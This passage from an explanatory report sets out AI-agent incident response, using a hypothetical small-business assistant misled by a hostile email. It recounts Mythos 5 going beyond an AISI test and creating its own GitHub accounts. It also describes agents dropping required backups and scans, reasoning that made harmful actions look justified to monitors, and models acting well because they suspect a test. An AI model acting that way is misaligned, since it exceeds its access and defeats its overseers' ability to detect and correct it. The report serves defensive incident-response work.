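The model may also have changed, since a provider can update or withdraw a hosted model. Replays on a successor would show the successor's behaviour rather than the original's. AISI could still run Mythos 5 and had access to its full reasoning. Most customers receive at most a summary of a model's reasoning, and summaries can mislead. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran their replays with summarised reasoning, 15% to 45% of the records contained text refusing to continue, depending on the model. They concluded that the refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries.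 An investigator with only the summary might have reported that the agent had objected to its task.

A replay also has to be realistic. The investigators left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it so often suspected it was in a simulation.

A model's own explanation is weak evidence even when it is complete. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists after-the-fact rationalisation, in which the stated reasons don't reflect the process that produced the action, among the ways agents fail. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' stated reasoning and acknowledged that it is unclear how to verify it. Their finding about what Mythos 5 did when the facts changed is therefore stronger than their account of its motives. Stated reasoning can also mislead monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident that Anthropic's monitor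 would probably have missed because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

### A response plan for Maria's assistant

Suppose that, besides sending the price list, the assistant has moved two of a client's emails to the bin, changed a guest count from 80 to 60 in Maria's order sheet, and saved a note saying that the dealer is an approved supplier.

The standard American guide to incident response is NIST's SP 800-61 Revision 3, from April 2025. It describes what a response should achieve, such as containing the incident, finding its root cause and restoring service, but leaves the detailed procedures to each organisation. Two guides from 2025 extend this approach to AI. The AI Incident Response Framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adds records that conventional logs lack, including prompts, tool calls and changes to an agent's memory. The GenAI Incident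 Response Guide from OWASP, a software security foundation, is for security teams dealing with generative AI and covers prompt injection. The table adapts conventional practice to Maria's case.

| Step | In a conventional incident | For Maria's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | Isolate the affected computer or account | Pause it between tool calls, and cancel its scheduled runs |
| 2. Revoke its credentials | Disable accounts and replace passwords | Also close any accounts or access the assistant created |
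| 3. Preserve the evidence | Copy logs and disks, and protect the copies from changes | Also keep the full context, saved notes, tool settings and model version |
| 4. Identify the content | Trace the root cause | Replay the session with suspect messages removed |
| 5. Find other agents that read it | Search for known malicious files and addresses | Search by sender and meaning as well, because the wording may differ |
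| 6. Reverse its actions | Restore systems from a clean backup | Undo individual changes in mail, files and contacts |
| 7. Check its memory | Remove malware that survives a restart | Remove notes based on the message |
| 8. Restart it | Restore normal service | Restart with less access, because the model can still be misled |

Maria should stop the assistant before investigating, because it may still be reading the dealer's message. She should preserve the evidence before undoing anything, because repairs will change it.

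#### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the security team noticed unusual data transfers only on 28 July. Most of that time passed before anyone noticed, so a faster way to stop the agents would have made little difference.

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel its access. If the assistant has its own token for the mailbox, Maria should revoke it and check that the mail provider rejects it, because Cline's attacker used a token the company thought it had deleted. If the assistant uses her own login, she has to change her password and end every open session. An agent may have access that nobody gave it. Mythos 5 opened its own GitHub accounts, which would not have appeared on any list of the credentials AISI gave it, so responders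 have to search the log of tool calls for new accounts, keys and mail-forwarding rules.

The context is the most fragile evidence, because compaction may replace the original text with a summary. The summary in AISI's incident described real people as "personas", so an investigator who had only the summary would have started from the model's mistake. Maria should also avoid asking the stopped assistant to explain itself in the same session, because her questions would become part of the context and its answer would prove little. An investigator who wants to question the assistant can use a copy.

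#### Finding the message and everyone who read it

In Maria's case, the dealer received the price list, so his message is the obvious one to test first. Without such a clue, an investigator can split the inbox in half, replay the session with each half, and keep dividing the half that causes the problem. For 40 messages this takes up to six rounds. If the message misleads the assistant only 2% of the time, each half needs about 149 replays, or nearly 1,800 in all. The method also fails if two messages mislead the assistant only together. Every replay needs simulated tools like AISI's, because otherwise it might send the price list again.

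The investigator should also be prepared to find no hostile message. The assistant may have sent the list because Maria's request was ambiguous, or because it chose a harmful way to finish a legitimate task, as Mythos 5 did.

If the message was the cause, Tom's assistant may have read it too, perhaps in different words, so a search for the exact text could miss it. A first search can also leave out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate set of incidents in which a misconfigured test connected Claude models to the open internet. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January.

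Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but four are too few to establish how many it would miss. iTnews reports that AISI similarly checked about 40,000 past transcripts.

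A small firm can use the same method on a smaller scale. If its logs record where content came from, ordinary software can list every session in which an agent read something from the dealer, and a person or a model can review only those sessions.

### Clearing the conversation does not undo the actions

Many AI products let a user delete a conversation and start a new one. If Maria does this, the dealer's message leaves the assistant's context, but the order sheet still lists 60 guests.

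In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) design a recovery process around this problem. They define "drift" as an agent's departure from its task, whether an attacker or the agent's own error caused it, and divide it into three types.

| Type of drift | Example | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only read things, and the cause is gone | The assistant misunderstood a date and searched the wrong week | Return to the point before the error and continue |
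| The agent only read things, and the cause remains | The dealer's message is still in the inbox | Return to that point, with a record of what went wrong, or the agent may repeat the error |
| The agent changed something | The assistant altered the order sheet | Undo each change as well, and involve a person if any change is irreversible |

For the second type, a warning in the agent's context works only if the model follows it, so Maria would be safer moving the dealer's message somewhere the assistant cannot read.

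The recovery process starts from a step that another detector has flagged as the possible start of drift. A small language model works backwards from there, checking whether each step fits the task. When a step doesn't fit, the model lists the changes the agent made and searches the affected application's documentation for a command that can reverse them. It stops once it finds several steps in a row that fit. It then either returns the agent to an earlier point or writes a report for a person.

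The current version doesn't reverse changes itself. A person handles every case in which something was changed, and automatic repair is left to future work. El Hamraoui and colleagues tested the process in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, and report that the small model could generally use information about the suspected starting point to reach the right decision. The process depends on that information, and it assumes that every step after the start of the drift is wrong. If the assistant had correctly confirmed a client's booking between two harmful actions, a person would have to make sure the confirmation was kept.

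Separating an agent's reads from its changes can also fail, because a request that looks like a read can send data out. In EchoLeak, data could leave when a browser loaded an image. A recovery tool that treated that request as harmless would return the agent to an earlier point and report a full recovery, even though an outsider had the data. Responders should count any request to an outside server as a possible disclosure.

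El Hamraoui and colleagues define a change as irreversible if nothing available at the time of recovery can restore the earlier state. By this definition, Maria can reverse the deletion of the client's emails while they are still in the bin. She can restore the guest count only if somebody recorded the old number, so the software should save the previous value whenever an agent overwrites something. She cannot take back the price list, because the dealer has already read it. Even if he agrees to delete it, she can only limit the harm, perhaps by changing the prices before she sends them to clients.

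Maria also has to delete the saved note about the dealer, and any later notes based on it, because neither starting a new conversation nor correcting the order sheet would remove them.

### An agent that meets an obstacle

Restarting the assistant with less access is sensible, but some tools it used before will then fail. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond when a protective step fails, such as a backup before an edit or a scan for sensitive information before an upload. In their threat model, an attacker makes the protective service fail, for example by using up a quota it shares with other programs. A prompt injection filter can't detect this attack because the attacker writes no instructions.

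The researchers tested seven models on 12 kinds of task, for a total of 756 runs. When the researchers made the protective step fail, the agents performed the sensitive action without protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When failures occurred at random points, the agents did this in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%), partly because fewer of those failures hit the protective step. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the user's task, so the run would have looked successful to the user.

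Agents also skipped required protections in 84 of 251 runs when nothing had failed, so written instructions to scan or back up a file were unreliable. Several of the models date from 2024 and 2025, but a newer one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had the same weakness. In a second experiment, it dropped protections in 7 of 36 runs when the protective service failed once, and in 20 of 36 when the service could fail three times. In 68 runs across four models, agents continued to plan unprotected actions even after a verification tool had correctly returned a negative result.

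An incident team can accidentally cause the same kind of failure. If it revokes a password that the scanning service also uses, the restarted agent may upload files without scanning them. AISI's test involved a more extreme obstacle. The task had no apparent solution, and Mythos 5 looked for one outside the exercise.

Ma and colleagues built a defence called ARGUS, which works differently from Kashyap and colleagues' kernel monitor of the same name. It uses ordinary software to keep a list of the protections that each sensitive action requires. The agent may change its plan freely, but before a sensitive action takes effect, the software checks for trusted evidence that the required protection is already in place, so a backup made after an edit, for instance, doesn't count.

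In a separate experiment with 864 runs, protection was lost 97 times, but never in the 576 runs scheduled with this check. This is expected, because the agent cannot bypass the rule. The check's guarantee covers only the tools connected to it.

Blocking unsafe actions left some work unfinished when the protective service failed. DeepSeek Flash safely completed 28 of 36 tasks with blocking alone, and 35 of 35 when the software also pointed it to a safe alternative. Completion is a poor measure of recovery, because the undefended DeepSeek V4 Pro finished all 36 of its tasks but kept the protections in place in only 19.

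In another test, the researchers scripted 112 actions that were permitted when the agent planned them but not when it carried them out, for example because someone had withdrawn permission. Software that relied on the earlier permission let all 112 through, while a version that checked again just before each action refused them all. If Maria approved a payment before she discovered the incident, revoking the assistant's authority will stop that payment only if the payment software makes this second check.

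After a restart, the assistant should stop and report when a protected step fails. Maria can first let it read mail and draft replies, then let it send mail again once the software restricts the recipients.

### When an incident is closed

NIST's guide has organisations declare the end of recovery according to criteria. In a conventional incident, one criterion is usually that someone has removed the weakness and tested the repair. Maria can't remove the assistant's susceptibility to hostile text, so if she waited for a cure, the incident might never close. She could instead close it when:

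- the mail provider refuses the old credentials in a test;
- someone has reversed each harmful action, or recorded that it is irreversible and dealt with the consequences;
- no agent can still read the message or any note based on it;
- ordinary software blocks the harmful action;
- a named person has accepted the remaining risk and set a date to review it.

The fourth condition is easier to test than the model's behaviour. A tester can send the forbidden tool call directly to the software, as a misled model would, and check whether the software blocks it. Maria could test a rule against mailing files to unknown addresses this way in a few minutes, whereas hundreds of replays could only estimate how often the assistant would try to break it.

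A newer model is not an adequate substitute for such a rule. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in AISI's 225 replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement may be partly due to the model suspecting that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended). In the 100 new challenges, Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, while the more recent Anthropic models raised it much more often. The investigators could not separate this effect from a real improvement, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

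For some harms, no rule could satisfy the fourth condition. If the dealer's message had only pushed his offer to the top of Maria's summary, software could not reliably detect the next attempt. She would have to decide whether an occasionally biased summary is still worth having, and read important messages herself. If the harm would be unacceptable and no outside control can prevent it, the agent should not return to that task.

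Closing an incident in this way could hide a recurring problem, because each new attack would look like an isolated case that the company had resolved. To avoid this, the company can link every related incident to its separate record of the model's susceptibility. It should also repeat its checks when it changes the model, gives the agent a new tool or widens its access, because any of these changes can invalidate the reasons for closing the incident.

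### Who has to know

Some of the people to notify may never have dealt with the company. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted was not a customer of AISI or Anthropic and had no part in the test. The notification list should therefore draw on the agent's tool calls as well as the customer database. Maria's list would include Tom, the client whose emails went into the bin, and anyone else who received a message the assistant should not have sent. Anthropic reports that it notified every affected party in its four incidents.

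She should also tell the company that provides the assistant, which may be the only one able to check whether the same message reached other customers. If the incident exposed personal data, the law may require a report to a regulator. In Britain, a firm has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A series of replays may take much longer than 72 hours, so the first report has to describe what happened before anyone can say why. AISI similarly published the basic facts on 4 August, a week after it discovered the incident, and its analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October.

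An outside investigator can help when the organisation reporting an incident also built or tested the agent. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of its own incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Such access has to respect the privacy of the people in the records. For the Mythos 5 investigation, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions.

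Maria's provider should take similar care with the hostile message, sharing it privately with the teams that need it and leaving its text out of any public report. Other companies could use the message to search their own agents' records, but an attacker could also copy it, as someone apparently did with the test issues that Khan left in public view before the attack on Cline.
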